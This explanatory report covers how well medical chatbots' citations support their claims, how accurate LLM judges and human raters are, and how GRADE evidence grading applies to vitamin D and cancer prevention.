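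Neither metric measures whether the answer is correct. Wang and colleagues tested a small open model, Llama-3-8B, on yes-or-no questions about biomedicine. When it answered from memory and software looked up citations afterwards, it got 71 percent of the questions right, with a citation recall of 59 percent. When it read retrieved papers before answering, it got 83 percent right, but recall fell to 49 percent. They explain that a paper can support a statement that is irrelevant to the question.

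MedCite searches twice, first for papers to read before answering and then for papers that support each finished statement. On one set of questions, GPT-4o had a citation recall of 54 percent and a precision of 57 percent when it cited retrieved papers as it wrote. MedCite raised these to 85 and 84 percent. But MedCite prompts the model to choose documents that support the statement, so the second search is unlikely to add a trial with the opposite result. A chatbot could score 100 percent on both metrics while citing only studies that agree with it.

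### What SourceCheckup found

Wu, Wu and colleagues published the SourceCheckup study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, in *Nature Communications* in April 2025. They asked seven models 800 questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of responses contained at least one statement that the sources didn't support, and some sources contradicted the response. Even when GPT-4o used web search, about 30 percent of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

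The 2024 preprint reports a separate run with 1,200 questions, five models and over 40,000 statement-source pairs. GPT-4 wrote the questions based on 400 web pages each from the Mayo Clinic, which writes for patients, UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. The models had to answer in two or three sentences with links to sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements, software downloaded the linked pages, and GPT-4 marked each statement as "found" or "not found" on each page. These two labels can't record partial support, and they put statements the source contradicts in the same category as statements it never mentions.

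| Model in the preprint | Links that work | Statements with support | Responses with support for every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Even when links from the four models without search worked, between 44 and 68 percent supported none of the statements in the response, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4 with search. The sources cited by GPT-4 with search supported every statement in close to 80 percent of its responses to Mayo Clinic questions, but in only around 30 percent of its responses to Reddit questions. Wu and colleagues note that the Reddit questions are more open-ended and often need several sources. Of the three sets of questions, the Reddit set is also the closest to what patients would ask a chatbot.

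Some statements are unsupported because the response cites no source, not because they misrepresent one. Over 20 percent of responses from GPT-4 with search gave no source, so every statement in them counted as unsupported. This probably helps explain why 54 percent of its responses were fully supported. If each statement had an independent 69 percent chance of support, only about 11 percent of six-statement responses would be, so the unsupported statements must be concentrated in certain responses.

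If those responses were about as long as the others, they account for roughly 20 of the 31 percentage points of unsupported statements. Among the responses that did give sources, only about 13 percent of statements would lack support. This is a rough calculation from the preprint, and the proportion may differ for GPT-4o in the published study. But it suggests that "30 percent unsupported" measures how often a reader cannot verify a statement from the links given, and probably overstates how often the model misrepresents what it cites.

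### How accurate are automated judges?

These results depend on GPT-4 as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. To test it for the preprint, three US-licensed doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict on 88.0 percent of the pairs, while two doctors agreed with each other on 85.2 percent on average. Stanford HAI highlights that GPT-4's figure is higher, but a majority verdict is more stable than a single doctor's, so it is fairer to compare GPT-4 with each doctor individually. GPT-4 agreed with the three doctors on 85, 88 and 81 percent of the pairs, about as often as the doctors agreed with each other.

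This test may have been slightly too easy. According to the methods section, the doctors scored whether GPT-4's decision was correct, and if they saw the decision first, it could have influenced them. Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs from GPT-4 with search that the judge had marked as unsupported, and agreed with the judge on 105. That is good evidence that few of these labels were wrong, but because the sample included only pairs marked as unsupported, it can't show how many unsupported statements the judge missed. The published study also reports that doctors' independent assessments support its results.

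Vladika and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o accepts false medical statements and how often it rejects true ones. They split each answer into statements, with a median of seven per answer, and had GPT-4o mark each one true or false. GPT-4o checked the statements against medical guidelines instead of the answer's own citations, but comparing a statement with a passage is much the same task in either case. It caught 78 percent of the false statements on the questions they used to refine their prompts, but only 46 to 52 percent on three other sets of questions. It accepted 96 to 100 percent of the true statements.

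A judge like this makes chatbots look better than they are. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 statements are unsupported, and the judge catches half of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It flags 59 statements, so the audit puts the share of unsupported statements at 6 percent instead of 10. Developers can make a judge stricter, but it then wrongly flags more statements. When Vladika and colleagues added four worked examples to their prompts, the share of false statements caught rose from 44 to 78 percent, but the share of flags that were correct fell from 95 to 61 percent.

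Wang and colleagues compared several judges with medical experts, using kappa to correct for agreement by chance.

| Judge | Kappa with experts, all citations together | Kappa with experts, one citation at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SciFive-MedNLI, a specialized medical model | 0.26 | 0.19 |

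All of these judges agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. SourceCheckup's 88 percent isn't directly comparable with these lower scores because it doesn't allow for agreement by chance. If GPT-4 and the doctors had each marked half the pairs as supported, 88 percent agreement would mean a kappa of 0.76, or about 0.63 if they had each marked 80 percent as supported. Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all the labels are the same. In one test by Vladika and colleagues, all four physician raters agreed in 85 percent of cases, but their kappa was 0.16.

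Surprisingly, two small open models did better than GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that the open models may have been trained on more medical literature, but can't verify this. A model's general ability seems to be a poor guide to its accuracy as a judge, so anyone who relies on a model for this should test it, with the exact prompt, on pairs that doctors have already labelled.

### Tests of newer systems

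The models tested in SourceCheckup are now old, so its rates may be quite wrong for current chatbots. More recent studies don't simply replace those rates, partly because they often measure something else and some also use old models. Vladika and colleagues published in September 2026, but their main tests used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

For *Answered with Evidence*, Baldwin and colleagues collected 2,972 questions that physicians and researchers had submitted to their company between 2022 and 2025. They put all of them to System and to the company's own library, Alexandria, and a random 1,739 to Perplexity. A single language model judged the answers. Green badges went to 50.1 percent of answers from Alexandria, 44.6 percent from System and 21.3 percent from Perplexity. (The abstract gives approximately 44 percent for "PubMed-based systems", but this is System's figure alone.)

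An answer can report the retrieved text faithfully and still not get the green badge because the text doesn't directly answer the question, so these figures don't measure how often the retrieved text supports the answers. The judge also assessed each answer as a whole, so one unsupported addition could keep a long and otherwise accurate answer from getting the badge.

Different systems earned green badges on the same questions little more often than chance would predict. System and Perplexity, which both search PubMed, each earned a green badge on the same 11.1 percent of questions, compared with about 9.5 percent expected by chance from their overall rates. The overlap between Alexandria and each of the other two is also close to chance. If green badges were a sign of well-established evidence, as Baldwin and colleagues suggest, the overlap should be larger. Whether an answer gets a green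 badge seems to depend mostly on what the system happened to retrieve, or on inconsistency in the judge.

Baldwin and colleagues didn't test OpenEvidence, and Lotan and colleagues' audit of its citations didn't cover support.

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) splits responses from chatbots that search the open web into small units and checks them against the cited evidence. It also labels whether the supporting source is credible. Without this label, a false claim copied accurately from an unreliable website would count as a success.

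### How often researchers misquote their sources

Medical researchers also cite papers that don't support their claims. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies that compared journal articles with the sources they cited. It estimated an error rate of 25.4 percent overall and 11.9 percent for major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all. The update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), pooled 46 studies and estimated 16.9 percent overall and 8.0 percent for major errors.

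The figures are lower because the rate is calculated differently, not because researchers have become more careful. Articles quote each reference about 1.6 times on average, so dividing the number of errors by the number of references overstates the rate. The update divides by the number of quotations instead, using an estimate where a study didn't report that number. When Baethge and Jergas applied this method to the original 28 studies, the rate was 17.0 percent, almost the same as in the update. They found no trend since the 1980s. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* also switched from references to quotations and found a rate of 14.5 percent.

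An early study by De Lacey and colleagues gives an example of a major error, an article that claimed immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, averaged 0.73 in the studies that reported it, but it was only 0.26 for minor errors in the one study Jergas and Baethge found with separate figures for each kind of error. The rate of major errors is therefore probably more reliable than the rate of minor ones. Results also vary between studies, and Baethge and Jergas would expect a new study to find a total error rate between 5 and 46 percent.

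The human studies cover only claims that have a citation, whereas SourceCheckup also includes responses with no sources and counts every statement in them as unsupported. The 16.9 percent and SourceCheckup's 30 percent therefore don't show that chatbots are nearly twice as bad as researchers. Leaving out the responses with no sources gives the rough figure of 13 percent for GPT-4 with search, which is best compared with the 8.0 percent of major errors. This comparison still makes GPT-4 look better than it should, because SourceCheckup counts a statement as supported if any source in the response supports it. Many of the human studies also count it as an error to cite a review for a result from an earlier paper. By that standard, citing a Mayo Clinic page for a trial result is an error, but SourceCheckup would accept the page.

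Citation precision is probably the closest match to the rate of major errors, since both concern whether a given source supports the claim at all. With MedCite, between 11 and 16 percent of GPT-4o's citations gave no support, depending on the set of questions. When GPT-4o cited retrieved papers as it wrote, 43 to 45 percent gave none. These rates may be somewhat too high because MedCite's documents are mostly abstracts, and a paper may support the claim outside its abstract. A system designed to find good citations may have an error rate fairly close to that of human authors, but GPT-4o did not when it was just given papers and asked to cite them.

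### Support does not establish strength

Suppose a trial finds that people who took vitamin D were less likely to develop cancer. The trial supports the statement "vitamin D reduced the risk of cancer", at least for its participants. It doesn't support "strong evidence shows that vitamin D reduces the risk of cancer", because a single trial can't show what other trials found. But both statements name the same treatment, disease and direction of effect, so a judge that checks whether the source supports most of the statement will pass both.

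Wang and colleagues gave their raters stricter rules, under which a source fully supports a claim only if it addresses every key term. A rater who considers "strong evidence" a key term would mark the pair as partly supported, and recall would be 0. Citation precision would still be 1.

A claim about the strength of evidence can also be lost before anyone checks it. SourceCheckup prompts GPT-4 to divide the answer into separate medical facts and to ignore statements about the response's limitations. GPT-4 might therefore reduce "strong evidence shows that vitamin D reduces the risk of cancer" to "vitamin D reduces the risk of cancer", and drop "but the trials were small". Neither overstating the evidence nor including an honest caveat would then affect the chatbot's score.

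Sometimes a chatbot describes the strength of the evidence without citing a source. Wang and colleagues reproduce a GPT-4o answer that cites papers for three statements linking obesity to poorer brain health, then concludes without a citation that there is "substantial evidence" that obesity is related to cognitive decline. An audit that only compares claims with their cited sources would skip that conclusion.

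Even a conclusion with citations can be accepted too easily. Another answer in the same paper concludes from "the available evidence" that avelumab is effective for bladder cancer, and the evaluation marks it as fully supported. The answer cites a plain-language summary of one trial and an analysis of the drug's cost-effectiveness, which presumably relies on the same trial. These sources may well support the conclusion, but they probably aren't two independent pieces of evidence.

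Human raters can be just as lenient. In their own earlier study, Jergas and Baethge accepted sentences such as "for a long time psychiatrists have debated about" a topic if the references were examples of the debate. Strictly, such a sentence needs a source that describes the debate as long. This is reasonable for a passing remark, but under the same rule, any two favourable trials would be enough to support "strong evidence shows".

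It is better to check the claim about strength of evidence separately from the medical claim. The checker can compare "vitamin D reduces the risk of cancer" with the cited papers, and "the evidence for this is strong" with a grade based on all the relevant studies. Requiring the source to use the word "strong" wouldn't be enough, because authors can overstate their results. If an abstract describes weak evidence as strong, a chatbot that repeats the phrase would pass that check.

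## Judging whether the evidence is as strong as stated

*Vitamin D*, a published review, calls the evidence that vitamin D can reduce the risk of cancer "robust". If a chatbot cited it for the claim that "strong evidence shows that vitamin D supplements prevent cancer", the citation would probably pass both earlier checks, because the paper exists and makes nearly the same claim. But the review first cites ecological studies, which found less cancer in places with more ultraviolet sunlight and didn't test supplements. A rater has to grade all the relevant evidence to find out whether "strong" is accurate.

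### How a rater grades the evidence

The rater first turns the claim into a question about one outcome, such as whether adults who take vitamin D develop cancer less often than adults who take a placebo. The rater then needs every study that addresses the question, and usually gets them from a recent systematic review because a new search is a lot of work. For *Association between Vitamin D Supplementation and Cancer Mortality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) narrowed 29,776 articles down to 12 trials.

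The rater then applies GRADE's starting levels and its reasons for lowering or raising a grade.

| Judgment | What the rater needs | Can one cited paper supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | The design of every relevant study | Only its own design |
| Risk of bias | How each trial assigned, treated, followed and measured its participants, and which analyses it planned | Mostly, but the planned analyses are often in a separate protocol or registry |
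| Inconsistency | The result and confidence interval of every trial | No |
| Indirectness | The participants, doses and outcomes studied, and those in the question | Yes, for its own participants |
| Imprecision | The pooled result, its confidence interval, and the smallest effect that matters | No, unless the paper is itself a meta-analysis, and even then someone has to choose the smallest effect |
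| Publication bias | Signs of unpublished trials, from registries or from a pattern in the published results | No |
| Reasons to raise | The size of the effect, its relation to dose, and the likely direction of any bias | Partly |

Assessing risk of bias takes the most reading. For randomized trials, many reviewers use Cochrane's RoB 2 tool, which covers randomization, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. The rater answers questions about each area and then rates the result as low risk, some concerns or high risk. The published report often doesn't contain the answers. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* (D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of remote therapies for alcohol and drug use in which selective reporting was the area that most often lacked information. The raters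 had to answer "no information" when they couldn't find a planned analysis in a protocol or registry.

The rater also has to combine these separate ratings into one judgment about all the trials, with no formula for doing so. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, rated the evidence as low risk if most of it came from low-risk trials. They used similar rules of thumb for inconsistency, based on I², the percentage of the variation between trials beyond what chance would produce. They generally called results consistent below 20 percent and inconsistent above 50 percent, and used their judgment in between.

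Raising a grade is unusual. According to *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, a rater can raise the grade of observational evidence only if the evidence has no problems in any of the five areas that would lower it. The sunlight studies start at low. Sunny and cloudy regions differ in many ways besides sunlight, so a careful rater would leave the grade at low or reduce it further, even though a steady decline in cancer with more sunlight might look like an effect of dose.

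### The vitamin D claim from start to finish

"Prevent cancer" most naturally means that fewer people develop it. For this outcome, Zhang and colleagues pooled 11 trials with 51,369 participants and found a relative risk of 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.06. A relative risk or hazard ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. About half of the participants came from one trial, VITAL, which compared 2,000 units of vitamin D a day with a placebo for 5.3 years. *Discordant Health Implications and Molecular Mechanisms of Vitamin D* gives VITAL's hazard ratio for cancer as 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.06.

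A rater could grade this result as follows:

1. All 11 trials are randomized, so the evidence starts at high.
2. Of the 12 trials in the whole review, five had a low risk of bias, six an unclear risk and one a high risk. This is arguable, but Zhang and colleagues did not lower the grade.
3. I² is 0 percent, so the trials are consistent.
4. The trials tested supplements and counted cancers, which is what the claim is about. Their participants were mostly in their late fifties or older, so the result is less certain for young adults.
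5. The interval is narrow. If 77 in 1,000 people develop cancer without supplements, it runs from about 5 fewer cancers per 1,000 to 5 more.
6. Statistical tests found no sign of missing trials.

Zhang and colleagues graded the evidence "high", meaning high certainty that vitamin D supplements make little or no difference to the number of people who develop cancer. The evidence is strong, but it contradicts the chatbot's sentence. A checker who compared only the word "strong" with the grade "high" would pass a false statement, so the checker also needs to compare the chatbot's claim with the study's finding.

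The fifth step depends on the smallest effect that matters. This interval doesn't rule out preventing 3 cancers per 1,000 people, so someone who considers that benefit worthwhile might lower the grade to moderate.

If "prevent cancer" means preventing deaths from it, the evidence is less clear. Zhang and colleagues pooled six trials with 61,882 participants and found a relative risk of 0.96 (interval 0.80 to 1.16), or 1 fewer death per 1,000 people (interval 4 fewer to 4 more). I² was 58 percent, and they lowered the grade to moderate for inconsistency. A stricter rater could lower it again for imprecision, because the interval includes both a fairly large benefit and a fairly large harm.

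An earlier review, Cochrane's *Vitamin D supplementation for prevention of cancer in adults*, covered trials up to February 2014. In the table, its results for deaths are for vitamin D₃, the form most trials used. The last column follows GRADE's standard wording for each level.

| Outcome and review | Trials | Relative risk (95% interval) | Grade | Wording the grade justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
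| Developing cancer, Cochrane | 18 | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.06) | Moderate | Supplements probably make little or no difference |
| Developing cancer, Zhang and colleagues | 11 | 0.99 (0.93 to 1.06) | High | Supplements make little or no difference |
| Dying of cancer, Cochrane | 4 | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) | Low | Supplements may reduce deaths |
| Dying of cancer, Zhang and colleagues | 6 | 0.96 (0.80 to 1.16) | Moderate | Supplements probably make little or no difference |

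The two reviews have almost identical results for developing cancer but different grades. Cochrane's reviewers judged most of the trials to have a high risk of bias, mainly because of commercial interests, and many participants had dropped out. Zhang and colleagues included a partly different set of trials and judged only one to have a high risk.

For deaths, the result itself changed. Several meta-analyses had found a benefit, including Guo and colleagues', which reported a relative risk of 0.88 with an interval from 0.80 to 0.96. The D-Health trial then assigned 21,310 Australians to either a large monthly dose of vitamin D or a placebo. Cancer deaths were somewhat more common with vitamin D, with a hazard ratio of 1.15 and an interval from 0.96 to 1.39. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between their result and Guo's to this trial. Before D-Health, a chatbot that wrote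 "strong evidence" could have cited a statistically significant meta-analysis, but Cochrane had already given the evidence a low grade, which indicated that the benefit might not last.

Daily vitamin D supplements may still reduce cancer deaths while large, occasional doses do not. *Vitamin D supplementation and total cancer incidence and mortality* (Keum, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports a relative risk of cancer death of 0.87 for daily doses (interval 0.78 to 0.96) and 1.05 for large, infrequent ones (0.88 to 1.26). A later analysis by Kuznia and colleagues included 14 trials with 104,727 participants. Its overall relative risk was 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02), according to HealthDay (2023). *From Routine Supplementation to Targeted Repletion* reports that the result for daily doses was again better, with 12 percent fewer cancer deaths.

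Raters who find a believable difference between subgroups should grade each subgroup separately. A rater who believes the effect really depends on the kind of dosing would no longer lower the grade for inconsistency, and might say that daily vitamin D probably reduces cancer deaths. But the difference between the two kinds of dosing in Keum and colleagues' analysis could be due to chance (p = 0.09). A chatbot should probably say no more than "daily supplements may slightly reduce deaths from cancer", and it would be wrong to claim "strong evidence" for either outcome.

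### Mismatches to look for

A checker without time for a full grading can still look for common ways in which an answer overstates its evidence. Vitamin D provides an example of each:

- The study is observational, but the answer claims a causal effect. *Vitamin D’s Impact on Cancer Incidence and Mortality* reports that people with low vitamin D in their blood have a 30 to 50 percent higher risk of colon, prostate and breast cancer. People with obesity tend to have low vitamin D and are also more prone to several cancers, so supplements might not change the risk. *Vitamin D and Health Outcomes* adds that genetic studies have not shown a causal link between vitamin D levels and cancer risk.
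- The study measured a surrogate outcome, a stand-in for the one that matters to patients. In the trials that Keum and colleagues pooled, average blood levels were 38 to 83 nmol/L at the start and reached 54 to 136 in people taking supplements, but they developed cancer about as often as the others. A trial that only shows higher blood levels is therefore poor evidence that supplements prevent cancer.
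- The study covered other people. *Vitamin D deficiency, supplementation, and colorectal cancer outcomes* cites a 30 percent improvement in survival among patients with colorectal cancer. That says little about whether healthy people can avoid the disease.
- The answer treats one small trial as settling the question. One trial in Zhang and colleagues' review, published by Lappe and colleagues in 2007, had only 891 participants, and its primary outcome was fractures. If 7.7 percent of such a group developed cancer, there would be about 34 cases in each half. Even with identical case numbers, the interval would run from about 0.63 to 1.6, so chance alone could easily suggest a large benefit.
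- The answer leaves out contrary trials. One that cites Guo and colleagues' meta-analysis for fewer cancer deaths but doesn't mention D-Health is accurate about its source and misleading about the evidence.
- The answer treats a recommendation as proof of strong evidence. A guideline suggests vitamin D for people over 75, but Tools for Practice, a Canadian series of evidence summaries for family doctors, points out that this relies on a subgroup result that did not differ significantly from the others.
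- The answer applies a subgroup result to everyone. Keum and colleagues found that daily vitamin D reduced cancer in people of normal weight, with a relative risk of 0.76, but not in people with overweight or obesity. Only three trials contributed to this comparison.

Reading the cited paper's abstract is enough to spot some of these mismatches, such as an observational design or a surrogate outcome, but not the omission of D-Health.

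Chatbots can also understate the evidence. The Cochrane review, which included 50,623 people, found "no firm evidence" that vitamin D increases or decreases cancer occurrence, but it also concluded that any reduction in risk was probably smaller than 5 percent. An answer that called the evidence "inconclusive" would sound cautious but wrongly suggest that researchers know hardly anything about the effect.

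A checker needs the date of the evidence as well as its grade, because a cautious summary of early results can become outdated. *Vitamin D Research Shows Fracture Reduction, Limited Effects on Cancer* (Nutraceuticals World, 2011) reported on a review with only three trials on cancer, which suggested that 1,000 units of vitamin D a day could reduce cancer risk. "Limited trials suggest a benefit" was a fair summary then, but it would be wrong today.

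### How far trained raters agree

Two trained people often give the same evidence different grades. Hartling and colleagues had pairs of experienced reviewers grade the evidence in three of their own reviews, on bronchiolitis in children, torn shoulder tendons and pain after hip fracture. The pairs made 111 assessments. For the overall grade, kappa was 0.44 for bronchiolitis and 0.18 for hip fracture. Kappa couldn't be calculated for the shoulder review because one reviewer gave every outcome the same grade, but the pair agreed in 58 percent of cases.

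Reviewers had particular trouble agreeing on precision, with a kappa of about 0.2 in all three reviews. They were unsure how large an effect had to be to matter, how to judge precision when nobody had pooled the results, and whether the usual rules applied to a finding of no difference, which is the kind of finding that vitamin D trials produced. Some thought a single study was enough for a "low" grade and would use "very low" only where there was no evidence.

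*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) reports better results. After two training exercises, ten students of health research methods and 15 members of the group that develops GRADE rated 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. The reliability for two raters was about 0.3 by impression, but 0.66 and 0.72 with GRADE. It rose to 0.74–0.80 with three raters and 0.79–0.84 with four.

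These figures seem to describe the reliability of an average over several raters, which is higher than that of one person. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the usual formula for the average of k raters is:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.49, the combined reliability is 0.66 for two raters, 0.74 for three and 0.79 for four. If one rater has a reliability of 0.56, the combined values are 0.72, 0.79 and 0.84. These values match the published ones almost exactly, so a single rater probably had a reliability of only about 0.5 to 0.56.

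That is closer to the 0.38 for individual raters using GRADE in a study by Wu, Chung and colleagues. *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE* randomly assigned raters to grade 100 Cochrane reviews with one system or the other. CHIMERAS did better, at 0.54, but its developers ran the comparison. The choice of system also greatly affected the grades. With GRADE, raters put 77 percent of the reviews at low or very low and 11 percent at high. With CHIMERAS, they put 10 percent at low or very low and 54 percent at high or very high.

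Newer studies have not settled how closely reviewers agree when they use GRADE. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, had 13 people grade analyses that compare many treatments at once. Their agreement when using GRADE ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, depending on the outcome, on a measure that tends to give higher values than kappa when most ratings fall in one category. In the 2026 review *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, the average kappa for GRADE was 0.75, but it was 0.5 for one pair of reviewers and 1.00 for another.

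Researchers disagree about which part of GRADE is hardest to rate consistently. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* cites work in which raters were most consistent about imprecision and risk of bias, whereas Hartling and colleagues found poor agreement on both. The difference may be due to how much the raters had settled beforehand.

Risk of bias can be even harder to agree on than the overall grade. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) asked four raters to apply RoB 2 to one outcome from each of 70 trials. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.16 for the overall judgment (interval 0.08 to 0.24). It was 0.45 for the randomization process, which trial reports usually describe, but only 0.04 for departures from the intended treatment in trials that assessed the effect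 of being assigned to it. *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, a preliminary report also by Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, states that the raters had no joint practice session beforehand. It gives a kappa of 0.27 for the first 30 trials, so agreement evidently didn't improve as they rated more.

Some review teams report much better agreement with the same tool. *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport* reports a kappa of 0.91 between two of its authors. But people on one team can agree among themselves on how to settle difficult questions that another team may settle differently. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, which used the older version of Cochrane's tool, compared the published ratings of 109 physical therapy trials with the consensus ratings of two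 outside reviewers who had not seen them. Kappa was 0.62 for how researchers generated the random sequence, but 0.02 for the overall risk of bias.

Raters agree far more on simpler questions. Hajjo, Sabbah and Bardaweel (2026), in *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, labelled each source that the two chatbots cited as reliable or unreliable. Their kappa was 0.842 for ChatGPT's 45 references and 0.935 for DeepSeek's 268. The three raters were the authors themselves, and they had a simple rule: journal articles, guidelines and official bodies were reliable, while commercial health sites and foundation blogs were not. (They also report one reference in each set on which all three chose different labels, which is impossible with only two labels, so the data may contain a small error.)

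| What people rated | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty with GRADE | Hartling and colleagues | Kappa 0.44 and 0.18, and 58% agreement in a third review |
| Certainty with GRADE, two raters | Mustafa and colleagues | 0.66 and 0.72 |
| Certainty with GRADE, individual raters | Wu, Chung and colleagues | 0.38 |
| Risk of bias with RoB 2 | Minozzi and colleagues (2020) | Kappa 0.16 |
| Risk of bias with the older tool, across teams | *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* | Kappa 0.02 |
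| Whether a source is reliable | Hajjo and colleagues | Kappa 0.842 and 0.935 |

The coefficients are not all on the same scale, but the gap between the last row and the others is too large for the difference in scale to explain. Under Hajjo and colleagues' rule, the *Vitamin D* review would count as reliable because it appeared in a journal. High agreement on source reliability therefore doesn't mean that raters would agree on the strength of evidence, or even that they have assessed it.

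### What disagreement means for an answer key

An answer key made from one person's grades will mark some correct answers as wrong. Suppose each rater gives the correct grade with probability a, and spreads any mistakes evenly over the other three grades. If two raters make their mistakes independently, they agree with this probability:

a² + (1 − a)² / 3

For raters to agree 58 percent of the time, a, the chance that a rater gives the correct grade, has to be about 0.75. A model that always gave the correct grade would then match only about 75 percent of one rater's grades. A model that matched 90 percent would have to match some of the rater's mistakes.

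Adding raters makes the majority's grade more likely to be correct. With three independent raters of this kind, at least two would choose the correct grade about 84 percent of the time. The improvement is likely to be smaller in practice, because raters with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. There may also be no single correct grade, since careful raters can choose different thresholds for how large an effect must be to matter.

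Discussion between raters seems to help less than expected. Mustafa and colleagues found no improvement when randomly paired raters agreed on a joint grade. Wu, Chung and colleagues found that pairs who reached a consensus were more reliable than individuals, at 0.52 compared with 0.38. But the formula above gives 0.55 for averaging two such raters, so discussion probably added nothing beyond the second opinion. Adjudication, in which a third person decides between two conflicting grades, gives every item a final answer but hides the disagreement unless the key preserves the original ratings.

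Calibration, in which raters practise on the same studies and compare their answers before the real work, looks more promising. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, tested it with four raters and 16 trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a first exercise on five trials, the raters' agreement was slightly worse than chance (kappa −0.15). The team then wrote instructions for answering RoB 2's questions in that review. Kappa rose to 0.11 on the same five trials and was 0.42 on the other 11. The raters hadn't assessed those 11 before the instructions were written, so the trials may just have been easier to rate.

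Longer training can help too. In *The impact of an online course on agreement rates* (Dorneles, Stein and colleagues, 2024), 48 Brazilian researchers agreed more with each other and with a standard answer after completing an eight-week course on GRADE.

The instructions settle questions that the tool leaves open. D'Souza and colleagues, for example, had to decide how to handle dropouts from addiction trials. They assumed that most had relapsed, so they accepted it as adequate if researchers had counted every dropout as a relapse. If researchers had instead estimated the missing results from other participants' data, the team could only rate the outcome as high risk. This rule is sensible for addiction trials, but it could be quite wrong for a vitamin D trial, where people may drop out because they have moved house. Calibrated raters agree more because they follow the same rules, so a bad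 rule will lead them all to make the same mistake.

Published grades don't avoid this problem, because each review team has its own rules. *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, a 2026 overview of acupuncture for swallowing problems after a stroke, regraded every outcome under the same criteria instead of using the grades in the reviews it covered. Two of its authors did the regrading because the team thought the existing grades might vary in completeness and strictness. Anyone who combines reference grades from many sources into one answer key must likewise either regrade the evidence or accept some inconsistency.

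It is better to keep items on which independent raters disagree, and to record each rater's grade, the finding it applies to and the date of the evidence. Keeping only the items on which they agree would make the answer key more reliable, but it would remove the borderline cases, where a chatbot most needs to choose its words carefully. A difference of one level should count as a smaller error than a difference of three. For the vitamin D claim, either "moderate" or "high" certainty of little or no effect on developing cancer could count as correct. "Strong evidence shows that vitamin D supplements prevent cancer" would still count as wrong, because both grades apply to a finding of little or no effect.

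## How well language models grade evidence

A language model can describe the strength of the evidence in its own answer to a patient, or it can grade studies for someone writing a review. A chatbot answering a patient often has only its memory or a few abstracts, while a reviewer would normally give the model the trial reports. Models have trouble in both roles, but some tests are much stronger evidence of this than others.

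### Grading a claim without seeing the studies

In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested whether models can grade the evidence behind a short clinical claim. The dataset contains 45,134 claims from six public sources, and 20,611 of them are graded high, moderate, low or very low. All 22 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and included medical models and models trained to reason before answering.

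Tayebi Arasteh obtained two grades from each model for 3,093 test claims:

1. The stated grade is the model's answer when a prompt asks it to rate the strength of evidence. One version of the prompt gave no examples (zero-shot), and another gave eight, two for each grade (few-shot).
2. The linear readout is a prediction from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads the claim. A simple statistical classifier learned from 14,425 other graded claims which patterns of activations go with which grade.

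If the readout does well and the stated grade does badly, the model may contain information about the evidence that its stated grade doesn't reflect. The table gives the median across models, along with two simple strategies for comparison.

| Method | Accuracy | Rank correlation with the correct grade | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% | 0 | 50 |
| Always answering "low" | 48.5% | none | 50 |
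| Stated grade, no examples | 22.2% | −0.03 | – |
| Stated grade, eight examples | 21.8% | 0.08 | – |
| Linear readout | about 47% | 0.34 | 71.8 |

Accuracy is the share of claims that receive exactly the correct grade. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the readout separates one grade from the others. For example, the AUROC for "high" is the chance that the readout gives a random "high" claim a higher probability of being "high" than a random claim with any other grade. Random guessing scores 50 percent, and perfect separation scores 100. Tayebi Arasteh averages the AUROC over the four grades, which gives the rare grades as much weight as the common ones.

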